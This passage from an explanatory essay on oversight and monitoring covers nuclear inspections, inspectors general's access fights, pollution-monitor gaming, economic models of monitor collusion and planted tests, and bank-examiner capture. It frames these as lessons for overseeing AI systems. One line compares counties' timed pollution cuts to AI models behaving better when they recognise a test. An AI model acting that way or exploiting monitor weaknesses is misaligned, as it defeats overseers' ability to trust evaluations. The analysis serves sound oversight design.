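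King also notes that the yearly number of more serious inspection findings has been about 70% lower since 2015 than in the fifteen years before. This is weaker evidence, because some of the fall came from a change in how the agency graded security problems, and because the number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. Nilsen reported that Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the staff cuts by saying that some inspections "don't yield a lot of findings". But an inspection that finds nothing may still have prevented problems, just as village officials in Indonesia stole less because they expected an audit.

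The commissioners also raised the threshold at which inspectors must document a minor problem. Plants still have to fix the problems that inspectors point out, but fewer will appear in reports. The number of findings will therefore fall even if nothing at the plants changes, and the NRC will find it harder to tell from that number whether the cuts were safe. A staff member formally objected to the new threshold, and the agency did not publish the objection.

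*NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, argues that more than 1,200 inspection hours a year is still substantial and that the NRC can add hours at plants that perform badly. This safeguard works only if the remaining inspections detect the bad performance. In September 2026 a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had assessed the combined effect of its many reforms on safety and independent oversight. It also asked for all the formal objections staff had filed.

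### Davis-Besse

Resident inspectors were on site at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio when corrosion nearly broke through the reactor. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers discovered that boric acid had eaten away the carbon steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin layer of metal to contain the pressure. Operators add the acid to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction, and it had leaked through cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid. The NRC's history of the case ranks it among the most serious nuclear safety events in the United States.

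The right to walk anywhere was of limited use for checking the reactor's lid. The lid sits inside the containment building, where radiation keeps people away while the reactor is running, and insulation hides much of its surface. People could examine it properly only during refuelling, about once every two years.

An inspector at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had seen a warning. GAO (2004) reproduces a picture of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid that the resident inspector saw during the refuelling shutdown of 2000. Boric acid is white, so rust-coloured deposits suggest that steel is corroding. But according to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry had concluded in 1993, and the NRC had agreed, that serious corrosion was unlikely because somebody would notice the leak first. Only two similar cases were known, both from 1987. An inspector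 who accepted this reasoning could easily have taken the deposits for a cleaning problem.

The plant's owner also misled the NRC. In 2001, after inspections at another plant had found cracked nozzles, the agency asked operators about the condition of their own. It wanted the nozzles at Davis-Besse inspected sooner, but the plant's answers helped persuade it to let the reactor run into February 2002. In 2006 the operating company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

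NRC headquarters was relying on written answers about the reactor's lid, although one of its own inspectors had already seen rusty deposits on it. The task force that investigated concluded that the damage could have been prevented. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it found that the owner had not given safety problems proper attention, that the NRC and the industry had not learned from experience at other plants, and that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that the task force made 51 recommendations and that senior managers endorsed all but two.

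Better access would have exposed the false answers sooner, but it would not have helped an inspector who did not recognise what was in the picture. A corrosion specialist might have recognised it. Resident inspectors have to know a little about everything, which is a reason for caution about giving them more of the visiting specialists' work. The residents will need training in what to look for, and someone outside the plant still has to compare their observations with what the company writes.

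### The fight over "all records"

Some inspectors general have had a different difficulty. They knew which records they needed, and the agency would not hand them over.

The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles inspectors general to "all records" relevant to the programmes they review. The Justice Department's inspector general had routinely received grand jury testimony, wiretap transcripts and people's credit information from the FBI, which is part of the department. In 2010 the FBI began to restrict or delay access to such material because other laws protect its confidentiality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department watchdog says it is being blocked from obtaining key records* (2015). Michael Horowitz, who later became the department's inspector general, told Federal News Network that no law or policy had changed, only "the legal position of the FBI".

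Horowitz (2015) told the Senate that the attorney general or the deputy attorney general could override the FBI, but only after deciding that the inspector general's review would help them manage the department. They were therefore judging the usefulness of an inquiry that might criticise them. Other agencies had similar disputes. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general complained to Congress about refusals and delays, including at the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad.

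In July 2015 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2015), whose opinions bind the rest of the executive branch, largely sided with the FBI. The inspector general had a general right to all records, but specific laws forbade officials to disclose certain material. The office concluded that those laws allowed the department to share the material for many of the inspector general's reviews, but not all. The argument was respectable, since courts often let a specific rule prevail over a general one, and an official who wrongly discloses grand jury testimony can be punished. But somebody at the department had to decide which reviews qualified, and the DOJ OIG (2015) objected that the agency under review would be deciding what its reviewer could see. The attorney general and her deputy promised to help the inspector general ask Congress to change the law.

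Congress first passed a spending law that barred the department from using its money to deny its inspector general timely access to records. In April 2016 this led to another opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (2016). That December, Congress settled the question permanently by passing the Inspector General Empowerment Act. According to text that the Justice Department (2015) later added to its published opinion, inspectors general have timely access to all of an agency's records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access.

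Agencies can no longer withhold a record from an inspector general by citing a general secrecy law. They can still be slow to hand records over, and the right of access covers documents rather than people. Most inspectors general cannot compel testimony from people who have left the government, so an official can avoid an interview by resigning.

### When the monitored system knows the date

A monitor with her own instruments can still be misled if the monitored system knows when she will use them. American counties have to keep particle pollution below national limits. Daily measurement is expensive, so the Environmental Protection Agency lets many stations measure only every sixth day and publishes the dates before the year begins.

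In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings of haze to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them. His data covered the areas around 1,193 stations in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution did not differ significantly among the five unmonitored days.

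Weather does not follow a six-day calendar, so it is unlikely to explain why pollution was lower on monitored days. Zou's other checks also point to deliberate timing. He found no such gap around stations that measured every day, or around more than 800 stations that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the six-day stations closed, the gap of about 2% in their areas disappeared. Pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on the rest, so somebody had been cutting emissions only on monitored days.

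This was more selective than the average suggests. The gap exceeded 7% where the previous month's readings were above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the yearly limit for fine particles, but there was no gap where the air had recently been clean. If ground readings fell by the same 7%, a county that was 5% over the limit could appear to meet it.

Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of the cuts. They face the penalties when a county breaks the limits, and they know last month's readings, which factories usually do not. They can also issue public warnings on days with bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. In a database covering 346 areas, these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That difference is only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, far too few to explain the whole gap, and Zou did not directly observe what caused the rest of it. Counties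 with many wood-products factories, which often run below capacity, were especially likely to have large gaps.

The stations measured the air accurately on the days they ran, but those days were cleaner than the others, so the readings could understate pollution without anyone falsifying them. The same concern arises with AI models that behave better when they recognise a test.

The gap fell to less than 0.3% at stations that measured every third day, which could be due to chance, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them too. Measuring daily would remove the opportunity for gaming, but by the EPA's 1993 figures, a station that cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule cost $41,000 on a daily one. Choosing the days at random would require no extra measurements, and a county that could not predict the days would have to cut pollution all the time. The EPA kept a fixed calendar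 because a random one is harder to administer.

Local agencies that run their own stations can also switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined a station in Jersey City that people suspected had been shut down deliberately during a huge traffic jam in 2013. The station recorded a third fewer measurements on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 stations nationwide, they found groups with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

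### Reasons to limit access

Companies often refuse access to protect their secrets. When the NRC was writing its access rule, one objector asked it to restrict inspectors' access to commercially sensitive information. The NRC refused, because the law already required federal employees to keep such information confidential and the agency checked every inspection report for it before publication. Another objector compared the inspections to the warrantless workplace searches that the Supreme Court had struck down in 1978. The NRC replied that every licence holder had agreed to inspections in advance.

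Inspectors could therefore see the secrets but not publish them. This is usually better than keeping the monitor out, since a company can call almost any embarrassing document a secret and outsiders cannot check whether it is one. It gives less protection when a single leak would be disastrous, as with a weapon design, because every additional reader adds some risk. An overseer might then admit fewer monitors, or have them read the documents in a secure room, without letting the company choose which documents they see.

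Privacy can be a stronger reason to withhold records, because the information is often about people who are not under scrutiny. The Peace Corps resisted giving its inspector general details of sexual assaults that volunteers had reported in confidence. Some victims might not come forward if they expected an investigator to read their reports. But an inspector general who cannot read the reports cannot tell whether the agency is handling them properly. Removing the names would largely address both concerns, though the investigator could not then ask victims whether the written accounts were accurate.

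Inspections also take up employees' time, which is a reasonable argument against duplicate drills and repeated requests for the same papers. It is a weaker argument against unannounced visits, because a plant cannot spend weeks preparing for them.

The monitor should report any limit on what it can see, whatever the reason. The GAO's standards for government auditors require them to disclose significant constraints on their work, including refusals and long delays in providing records or access to people. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Reporting a refusal has some consequence for the monitored system and alerts the overseer to a place worth checking.

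A monitor can easily report refusals, because she knows about them. She should also disclose who selected the records she read, whether the monitored system knew when she was coming, and which conclusions rest only on the system's own account. If the monitor at the chemical works had written one sentence saying that the managers chose every file, that would have been enough for the overseer to send his engineers. She could not have listed folders she had never heard of, but she could have explained how she looked for them, for example by checking whether there were as many test records as the legal schedule required.

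## Capture by bargain

A monitor who has seen all the evidence may still agree to keep quiet about it. Collusion is a bargain in which the monitor stays silent and the monitored system gives her something in return, even if the two never state the terms.

Most economic work on collusion builds on a model that the economist Jean Tirole published in 1986. It has an overseer, a manager whose work the overseer cannot observe, and a monitor who can sometimes find out what the manager has done. All three care only about their own gain, so the overseer has to make an honest report worth more to the monitor than anything the manager can offer.

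### What a true report costs

Events in the model happen in this order:

1. The overseer announces what the monitor will earn for each possible report.
2. The manager does his work, well or badly.
3. The monitor investigates. She finds either hard information about his work or nothing conclusive.
4. The manager learns what she has found, and the two can make a secret deal.
5. She reports, and the overseer pays or punishes both of them accordingly.

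Because the monitor cannot forge evidence, the only lie open to her is that she found nothing. The manager would pay for that lie only if the evidence counts against him, and he would pay no more than the report would cost him, an amount *G*. Secret payments usually lose some of their value on the way, since a monitor who dare not bank the money has to take it as gifts or holidays. If she gets only a share *k* of what he spends, she reports truthfully as long as

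*r* ≥ *k* × *G*

where *r* is the extra pay she earns for producing the evidence instead of saying that she found nothing.

Suppose a monitor has proof that a dye works has been dumping waste in a river. Her report would cost the manager $30,000, and a secret payment is worth only 60% as much to her as it costs him. If he spends the full $30,000, the payment is worth $18,000 to her, so the overseer must offer her at least that much for a true report.

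The overseer can recover much of this money by cutting the monitor's fixed pay. If the monitor finds dumping on one visit in ten, the rewards average 1.8 per visit, so cutting her fixed pay by that amount would leave her average income unchanged. But her income would then depend on luck. In Tirole's 1986 model the monitor dislikes that risk, and the overseer has to compensate her for it. In a later version, Tirole simply assumed that part of each secret payment is lost. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes this loss to the same dislike of risk. If that is right, the share lost varies with the amount at stake, so the 60% is not a constant.

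Back-checks like those in Gujarat reduce the reward needed to keep a monitor honest. Suppose the overseer back-checks 20% of reports and fines the monitor 50 for hiding evidence. Silence then costs her 10 on average, and the reward she needs falls from 18 to 8. This assumes that the manager keeps his gain of 30 even when a back-check exposes him. If he loses it, silence is worth only 24 to him and 14.4 to her, and a reward of 4.4 is enough.

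Heavier fines on the manager have the opposite effect. If the report would cost him 60 instead of 30, he can offer twice as much for silence, and the reward needed without back-checks doubles to 36. An overseer who raises fines but leaves the monitor's pay alone may hear of fewer violations. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) concludes that shareholders who rely on a corruptible auditor should not aim for maximum deterrence, even if they can punish the manager without limit.

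A manager can also pay the monitor not to look, which leaves no evidence for her to hide. Suppose looking takes effort worth 1 to her. With a reward of 18 and one chance in ten of finding something, looking earns her 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 on average. A manager who does not know what she would find expects to lose 3 from a proper inspection. If he offers her all 3, she accepts, because the bribe is worth 1.8 to her. To outbid him, the overseer would have to raise the reward to 28. The extra 10 is the value of her effort divided by the chance of finding something, so it is small when looking is easy and usually turns up evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) finds that the overseer can then ignore this kind of collusion.

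### When to tolerate a bribe

Tirole argued that, in many circumstances, an overseer gains nothing by leaving room for a bribe. An overseer who can foresee the bribe can pay the monitor the same amount directly and also learn the truth.

The argument for rewarding monitors is weaker when some are honest and the overseer cannot tell which. An honest monitor would report for nothing, but the overseer has to offer her the reward too. If one monitor in ten is bribable, a reward of 18 changes only one report in ten, so the overseer pays 180 for each extra violation that comes to light. If half are bribable, the overseer pays 36. An overseer who values a report at 100 should therefore pay the reward when half the monitors are bribable, and tolerate an occasional bribe when only one in ten is. Tolerating bribes also weakens deterrence, since managers have less to fear when they might meet a monitor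 who takes them. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) weighs this loss of deterrence against the expense of the rewards.

Similar conclusions hold in other models where the overseer cannot see how hard the monitor works, or cannot stick to a contract once the facts are known.

### False accusations

Rewards for bad news are dangerous when the information is soft, meaning that the monitor can make it up. If her word is the only evidence that the dye works broke a rule, she can invent a violation and collect the 18. An innocent manager would then lose 30. He could pay her not to report him, but a payment worth 18 to her would also cost him 30. Since he loses as much as a guilty manager would, he has no reason to obey the rules.

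Economists distinguish bribery, in which a manager pays a monitor for a report that is too favourable, from extortion, in which he pays to avoid one that is too harsh. Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010) argue in *Bribery versus extortion* that an overseer may do best to tolerate bribery but should never tolerate extortion.

They study a case between hard and soft information, in which a monitor can hide evidence by herself but can forge it only with help from the person she is watching. For example, a police officer can throw away a drunk driver's blood sample on her own, but swapping it for a clean one is much easier if the driver cooperates.

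In their model, the owner of a firm sees whether a worker's project succeeded. Success proves that the worker made an effort. Failure may be due to bad luck, so the owner sends a monitor, who finds proof that the worker made an effort, proof that he shirked, or nothing conclusive. Suppose the owner wants to pay the worker 100 after a failure only if there is proof that he made an effort. When the monitor finds nothing, she and the worker can forge the proof and share the 100.

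The owner could prevent this forgery by paying the monitor 100 for reporting that she found nothing. But a monitor who has found genuine proof of work would then earn more by hiding it, or could charge the worker for reporting it. To stop both the forgery and the extortion, the owner has to pay the worker 100 whenever the monitor reports finding nothing, and pay the monitor nothing extra for that report.

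That remedy can make the monitor useless. Suppose effort leads to success 60% of the time, and the monitor discovers the truth 40% of the time. A worker who makes an effort fails 40% of the time and collects the 100 each time. A worker who shirks always fails, and collects the 100 whenever the monitor finds nothing, which is 60% of the time. The payment now rewards shirking, so the owner would do better to ignore the monitor.

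If the owner lets the monitor and the worker forge proof of effort and they split the money evenly, a worker who can prove his effort gets 100, a worker about whom the monitor found nothing keeps 50, and a proven shirker gets nothing. The bribe acts as a fine when the monitor finds nothing, which restores some of the worker's incentive to make an effort. Extortion weakens that incentive because it takes money from a worker who did make the effort.

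Khalil and colleagues offer only indirect real-world evidence. They note that extortion seems to be a bigger problem in poorer countries, where officials rely more on soft information and the people they inspect have fewer alternatives. Many other differences between rich and poor countries could explain the pattern.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model the state should punish bribery and framing (filing the false charge) as heavily as it can, but should not punish extortion. The disagreement arises mainly because Polinsky and Shavell assume that honest outside enforcers sometimes catch corrupt officials, whereas Khalil and colleagues assume that the overseer has only the monitor to enforce the rules. It also depends on how often there is an opportunity to frame an innocent person. If such opportunities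 are rare, the overseer loses little by concentrating on bribery.

An overseer with honest back-checkers can sometimes prevent both. Suppose the overseer of the dye works back-checks 20% of all reports and fines the monitor 50 for any false one, whether too lenient or too harsh. Inventing a violation then costs her 10 on average. A reward between 8 and 10 beats the manager's bribe but doesn't make a false accusation profitable. The monitor can still threaten to frame the manager, but he has no reason to believe her. This works only if the back-checker can tell an invented violation from a real one that the manager has since cleaned up, which is much easier with a buried pipe than with a missing pair of gloves.

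#### Silence bought with a threat

Some managers silence monitors with threats, which they need not carry out if the threats work. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, model a manager who can threaten to retaliate if the overseer ever intervenes. If the overseer investigates after every report and at no other time, the manager can infer from any investigation that the monitor reported him. Acting promptly on reports would deter wrongdoing if monitors always told the truth, but it also makes it easier for managers to punish those who do.

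The overseer can protect monitors by investigating some places that nobody has reported. Suppose monitors at ten out of a hundred factories report violations, and the overseer investigates those ten and another thirty picked at random. A manager under investigation then knows only that there is a one in four chance that his monitor reported him. The thirty extra investigations cost money, and a ruthless enough manager may retaliate anyway.

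### Who monitors the monitor?

The person who carries out a back-check may be open to bribery too. Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model has an internal auditor, who costs the shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who never colludes but is expensive. The shareholders therefore rely on the internal auditor day to day and send the external one at random.

Whether external audits are worth the money depends heavily on how much the monitor stands to lose. Suppose an external audit costs 20. Auditing a fifth of the dye works reports then costs an average of 4 per visit. The audits cut the reward for a true report from 18 to 8, but the overseer pays that reward on only one visit in ten, so they save 1 per visit. If the evidence is hard, the overseer would do better to pay the 18 and skip the audits. If a monitor caught hiding evidence loses 500 instead of 50,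 auditing 2% of reports deters her equally well and costs only 0.4 per visit. Few monitors could pay a fine of 500, but a professional who would lose her licence may face a loss of that size.

The overseer also has to keep sending in the external auditor even when audits stop finding anything. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study an overseer who cannot commit in advance to auditing. They show that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can then be useless, no matter how stiff the penalties for fraud are, and that this creates a demand for independent outside auditors.

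Kofman and Lawarree assume that the external auditor cannot be corrupted, but the Gujarat auditors, who were outsiders paid by the plants, were corruptible. Even corruptible monitors can give an overseer some protection. If the overseer sometimes sends a second monitor without telling the first, a manager who wants silence has to bribe both, and each monitor can earn a reward by exposing the other.

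Adding more layers of monitors does not by itself prevent capture. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) models a chain of guardians, each watching the one before. Any two neighbours can privately agree to cancel a punishment that would hurt one of them more than it would help the other. Strulovici concludes that no one will guard the guardians if none of them has ethical motives and the overseer cannot offer unlimited rewards or punishments.

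### Planted violations

Some monitors take no bribes but do not bother to look. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to check every night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a shortfall, or for finding none, he will skip the counting and report whichever result earns the bonus. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

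Ann's solution is to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortfall, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. He does not know which kind of night it is until he has counted the money.

The payments follow from a formula that Rahman gives for a similar case. Suppose Bob needs $1 to make up for the effort of counting, and Ann takes money one night in ten. She pays him $10 for the right answer on those nights and $1.11 on the other nine. Counting earns him $2 a night on average, or $1 after his effort. He also earns $1 on average if he doesn't count and always reports that the till is correct, or always reports a shortfall. Any small increase in both payments makes counting his best choice. The less often Ann takes money, the more she has to pay him for catching it. If she took money only one night in a hundred,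 she would have to pay about $100, which many overseers could not afford.

Many organisations already use versions of this method. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens American air passengers, projects images of bombs onto inspectors' X-ray screens and sends testers through with hidden weapons. GAO investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the US border to see whether guards would notice. Police departments in New York and Oakland dropped wallets containing marked money near officers chosen at random, to find out whether they would hand in the full amount. Rahman takes these cases as evidence that the idea is practical, but they do not show how much the method improves inspectors' performance.

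A planted violation has to look like a real one without doing the same damage. Bob also has to believe that the shortfalls he finds could be Ann's doing. Her rules pay him nothing for reporting a waiter's genuine theft on a night when she has left the till alone. He reports it anyway because he cannot tell the difference and the prize for catching a plant is much larger. With these payments, he would report shortfalls unless genuine thefts were about nine times as common as planted ones.

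A bribe removes that uncertainty. If the waiter admits the theft to Bob and offers him a share, Bob knows that Ann did not take the money. Under her rules he then earns nothing for reporting the theft and $1.11 for denying it, on top of the bribe. To get him to report it, Ann would have to reward him for reporting genuine thefts too, as in Tirole's model. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme does not prevent collusion. In his workplace version, the overseer privately tells a worker to slack off on some days and checks whether the monitor reports it. Rahman finds payments that stop the worker from giving the secret away, but if there is only one worker, the monitor can still buy it.

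An overseer can plant bribe offers instead of violations. Police investigators have set up fake gambling dens to see whether officers would offer protection for money. If one bribe offer in five at the dye works came from an undercover tester, and accepting a tester's offer cost the monitor 50, an offer worth 18 would bring her only 4.4 on average. The overseer could then get honest reports with a much smaller reward.

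### Where real bargains differ from the models

A payment in kind can be worth more to the monitor than it costs the manager, although the models usually assume that secret payments lose value, as the gifts to the dye works monitor did. A company that needs a consultant anyway loses almost nothing by choosing the monitor's firm, but the contract may be worth a great deal to her. Chinese cities used this kind of payment with the firms that ran their pollution sensors. A later job offer is another example. If a favour that costs the manager 30 is worth 45 to the monitor, the reward needed for an honest report rises from 18 to 45. Favours are also harder to prove than cash, so back-checks and penalties deter them less.

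Tirole and most of his successors also assume that the two sides keep their secret agreement, though no court would enforce it. A manager who has his clean report could refuse to pay, and a monitor who has been paid could report him anyway, so strangers who meet once may fail to strike a bargain. If the same monitor returns every year, both have something to lose by cheating. She also becomes easier to bribe, because if she reports a fault that she hid last year, the overseer will ask why she missed it. Rotating monitors between postings after a fixed time brings in a successor who has not hidden any earlier faults. It also gives the manager and the monitor less reason to trust each other when they know she is about to leave.

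Most of these models also simplify by assuming that the monitor does not care about the work. Many real monitors do, and they need a smaller reward or none. If hiding the dumping would trouble her conscience as much as losing 20, she will refuse a bribe worth 18 without any reward, back-check or trap. One such person high in Strulovici's chain of guardians could be enough to make the others behave. But an overseer cannot easily tell in advance who has so strong a conscience, and the monitors most willing to claim one are not necessarily telling the truth.

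Caring about the work can also lead a monitor to hide evidence. Like the inspector who left out the failed pump tests, she may trust the people she watches and fear that they would lose their jobs if she reported it. Because the manager does not have to bribe her, she would pass every test that uses a planted bribe.

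## Capture by familiarity, career and dependence

A monitor can come to favour the people she watches without any open or tacit bargain with them. In that case, a larger reward for true reports may do little to change what she writes.

Suppose four examiners work at the same bank. Each notices that its traders often exceed their risk limits, and each leaves this out of the report. Maria has come to think, as the traders do, that the limits are too strict. Tom hopes the bank will hire him in a few years. Grace needs the traders to explain their positions to her every morning and does not want those conversations to become unpleasant. Daniel fears that if he reports the breaches, the bank will stop telling him about unusual deals.

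Each of them would need a different remedy. Banning monitors from taking jobs at the bank would remove only Tom's motive. Grace might write more freely if she worked from her agency's own office. Daniel needs a legal right to the information and an overseer who enforces it. Maria thinks she is right, and she may be, so none of these remedies would change her report.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the law professor James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for cases like Maria's. ProMarket quotes his argument that regulators decide partly for "reasons other than their material self-interest or their consciously held policy beliefs". Kwak describes three such influences. People more readily accept the views of those they see as their own kind, those they look up to, and those they know socially. An examiner who studied with the bank's lawyers, earns a fraction of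 their pay and eats lunch with them is open to all three, and may write the report the bank wants without being bribed.

### The New York Fed

Large American banks have long had government examiners on site for most of the year. Anthropic compared METR's staff to these examiners. Some work for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, and others for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They read internal reports, sit in on meetings and question staff. Supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what relations between the examiners and the bankers are like.

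After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim to find out what had gone wrong. Beim, a former investment banker who taught at Columbia University, had already advised the New York Fed on how it examined banks, as Beim (2014) told the Senate. His 27-page 2009 report was confidential, but ProPublica later described it in an investigation that Common Dreams (2014) reprinted. According to the report, examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting their superiors. Managers sought consensus and weakened findings by passing them through several layers of vetting. A number of people told Beim that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and so looked less hard for problems and pursued them less forcefully.

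One supervisor told Beim that he had seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job", according to CU Times (2014). That is hardly long enough to make friends at a bank, so new examiners may have been learning deference from their colleagues. Some of Beim's interviewees instead blamed a lack of seniority, training and confidence among the staff who dealt with each bank. An examiner who cannot tell whether a banker's explanation is correct will often accept it. If that was the problem, examiners needed more time to learn the business, and moving them between banks more often would have made it worse.

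Beim relied on what staff told him soon after a disaster, when everybody knew that supervisors had missed something. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 and placed at Goldman Sachs, provided much more direct evidence by secretly recording about 46 hours of conversations. In one, her team discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that her superior, Mike Silva, considered legal but shady. The team had questioned Goldman about the deal, and one supervisor worried that the firm would take the questions as criticism and not disclose such a deal again.

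Goldman had to hand over what examiners asked for, but the examiners would often not know what to ask about unless somebody at the firm mentioned it. A legal right of access does little to secure this volunteered information, and examiners may treat a bank leniently so that its staff keep offering it.

Segarra concluded that Goldman had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, she refused to change the finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months in the job. She sued, alleging that it had punished her for doing what Beim had recommended. The New York Fed said it had dismissed her for poor performance. The courts threw out the case on legal grounds without deciding whether she was right about Goldman.

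Her superiors had some grounds for disputing her finding, because Goldman's code of conduct contained a section on conflicts of interest, and whether that amounted to a policy was a matter of judgement. The recordings are good evidence that one team worried about annoying the bank, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the disputed finding. A senator nevertheless complained at a November 2014 hearing, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*, that the New York Fed seemed to be back to "business as usual".

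### Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, collapsed when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank and knew about many of its weaknesses. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The Fed's review, under its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, found that supervisors had been unwilling to be hard on Silicon Valley Bank's managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023). They kept rating the bank's liquidity (its ability to raise cash quickly) as satisfactory while the evidence against it mounted. As bankregblog points out in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Barr's review traced the problem back to the one Beim had described,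 quoting the earlier finding of excessive "deference from supervisors, particularly during profitable periods".

Deferring to a profitable bank can seem sensible, because its profits make examiners' concerns look mistaken. An examiner who keeps raising those concerns can seem stubborn until the bank fails.

Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution criticised Barr's review for leaving this out, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Becker's seat is a reason for suspicion, but directors of the regional Feds have no part in supervision, so his seat does not show that he influenced any finding.

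Some of the caution came from policymakers. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the 2023 review explains that, given policymakers' directions, supervisors did not want to appear to impose large-bank standards on smaller banks too early. An examiner who holds back for that reason is deferring to the overseer, but the bank still benefits.

In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, presented a second review, by the consultancy Starling. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), its preliminary findings were that supervisors knew, or should have known, of the main weaknesses by March 2022. Some thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. Starling did not blame the looser banking rules of 2018 or any directive from Randal Quarles, who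 had led supervision until October 2021. Senators had argued the opposite in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June, citing Barr's review as proof that Quarles's effort to change the supervisors' culture had an effect.

Neither review came from a disinterested monitor. Barr's staff were examining their own institution. Bowman had criticised their account before she commissioned the second review from Starling, a firm Quarles had done work for. Several former Fed employees refused to talk to Starling, and the Fed has not released the firm's full report. Both reviews nonetheless found that supervisors had seen trouble and hesitated, which is hard to explain by a lack of access.

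### Bank examination in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the bank regulators have changed how examiners work, and the changes affect each of the four examiners' motives differently.

Bowman now requires monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors, which should reduce the vetting problem that Beim described. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, promised "more direct validation" of large banks' balance sheets in *One Year Accomplishments* (2026). If examiners check more of the figures themselves, they will depend less on what bankers tell them.

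Other changes give the banks more influence. In October 2025 two senior Fed officials told staff to concentrate on risks that could do serious financial damage (Aiken and Williams, 2025, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). They also told examiners to stop checking for themselves when a bank says it has fixed a fault, and to rely instead on the bank's internal auditors, whom the bank pays, unless the examiners have rated those auditors unsatisfactory.

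The same memo stopped most "horizontal reviews" of large banks, in which examiners look at one issue across several banks at once. Bankers had complained that examiners used these reviews to search for problems without any specific concern. But comparing banks is one of the few ways to discover that a resident examiner has come to see an unusual practice as normal. Maria might reconsider her traders' breaches of their limits if she saw that traders at five other banks kept to theirs.

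Aiken and Williams also told examiners to invite a bank's views on whether a formal warning is justified. Banks may report examiners who ignore the new standards to senior Fed staff, according to the Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026). Banks need somewhere to complain about unreasonable examiners, but in January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some supervisors had sidelined examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. Six Democratic senators asked her whether this was true in a February letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). If it was, even examiners who want nothing from a bank have reason to care what its executives think of them.

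Bank supervisors will also issue fewer formal warnings and have fewer staff. In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a rule that generally allows formal warnings only for practices that could reasonably be expected to do material financial harm or that have broken a banking law. Lesser weaknesses become observations, which a bank may ignore, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision on Material Financial* (2026). The Fed plans to cut its supervision division in Washington from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Banking Dive. Barr, who remained on the Fed's board, said the cut would limit findings and slow supervisors down, Fortune (2025) reported. Supporters expect supervision to improve, because examiners who waste less time on paperwork can look harder at the risks that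 cause banks to fail.

The OCC is reducing examiners' contact with banks. OCC (2026) listed limits on workdays per examination among its reforms for small banks. *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in September Gould announced limits on how many days examiners may spend at the banks they oversee. Gould aims to narrow supervision, but fewer days on site would also give examiners less time to grow fond of a bank.

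Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, found that after a federal regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and ran a higher risk of failure than similar banks nearby. This suggests that closeness had not mainly made the supervisors lenient. Most of these banks were not giants with resident teams of supervisors, where contact is much closer and the effect of closeness could be different.

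### Does the hope of a job make monitors lenient?

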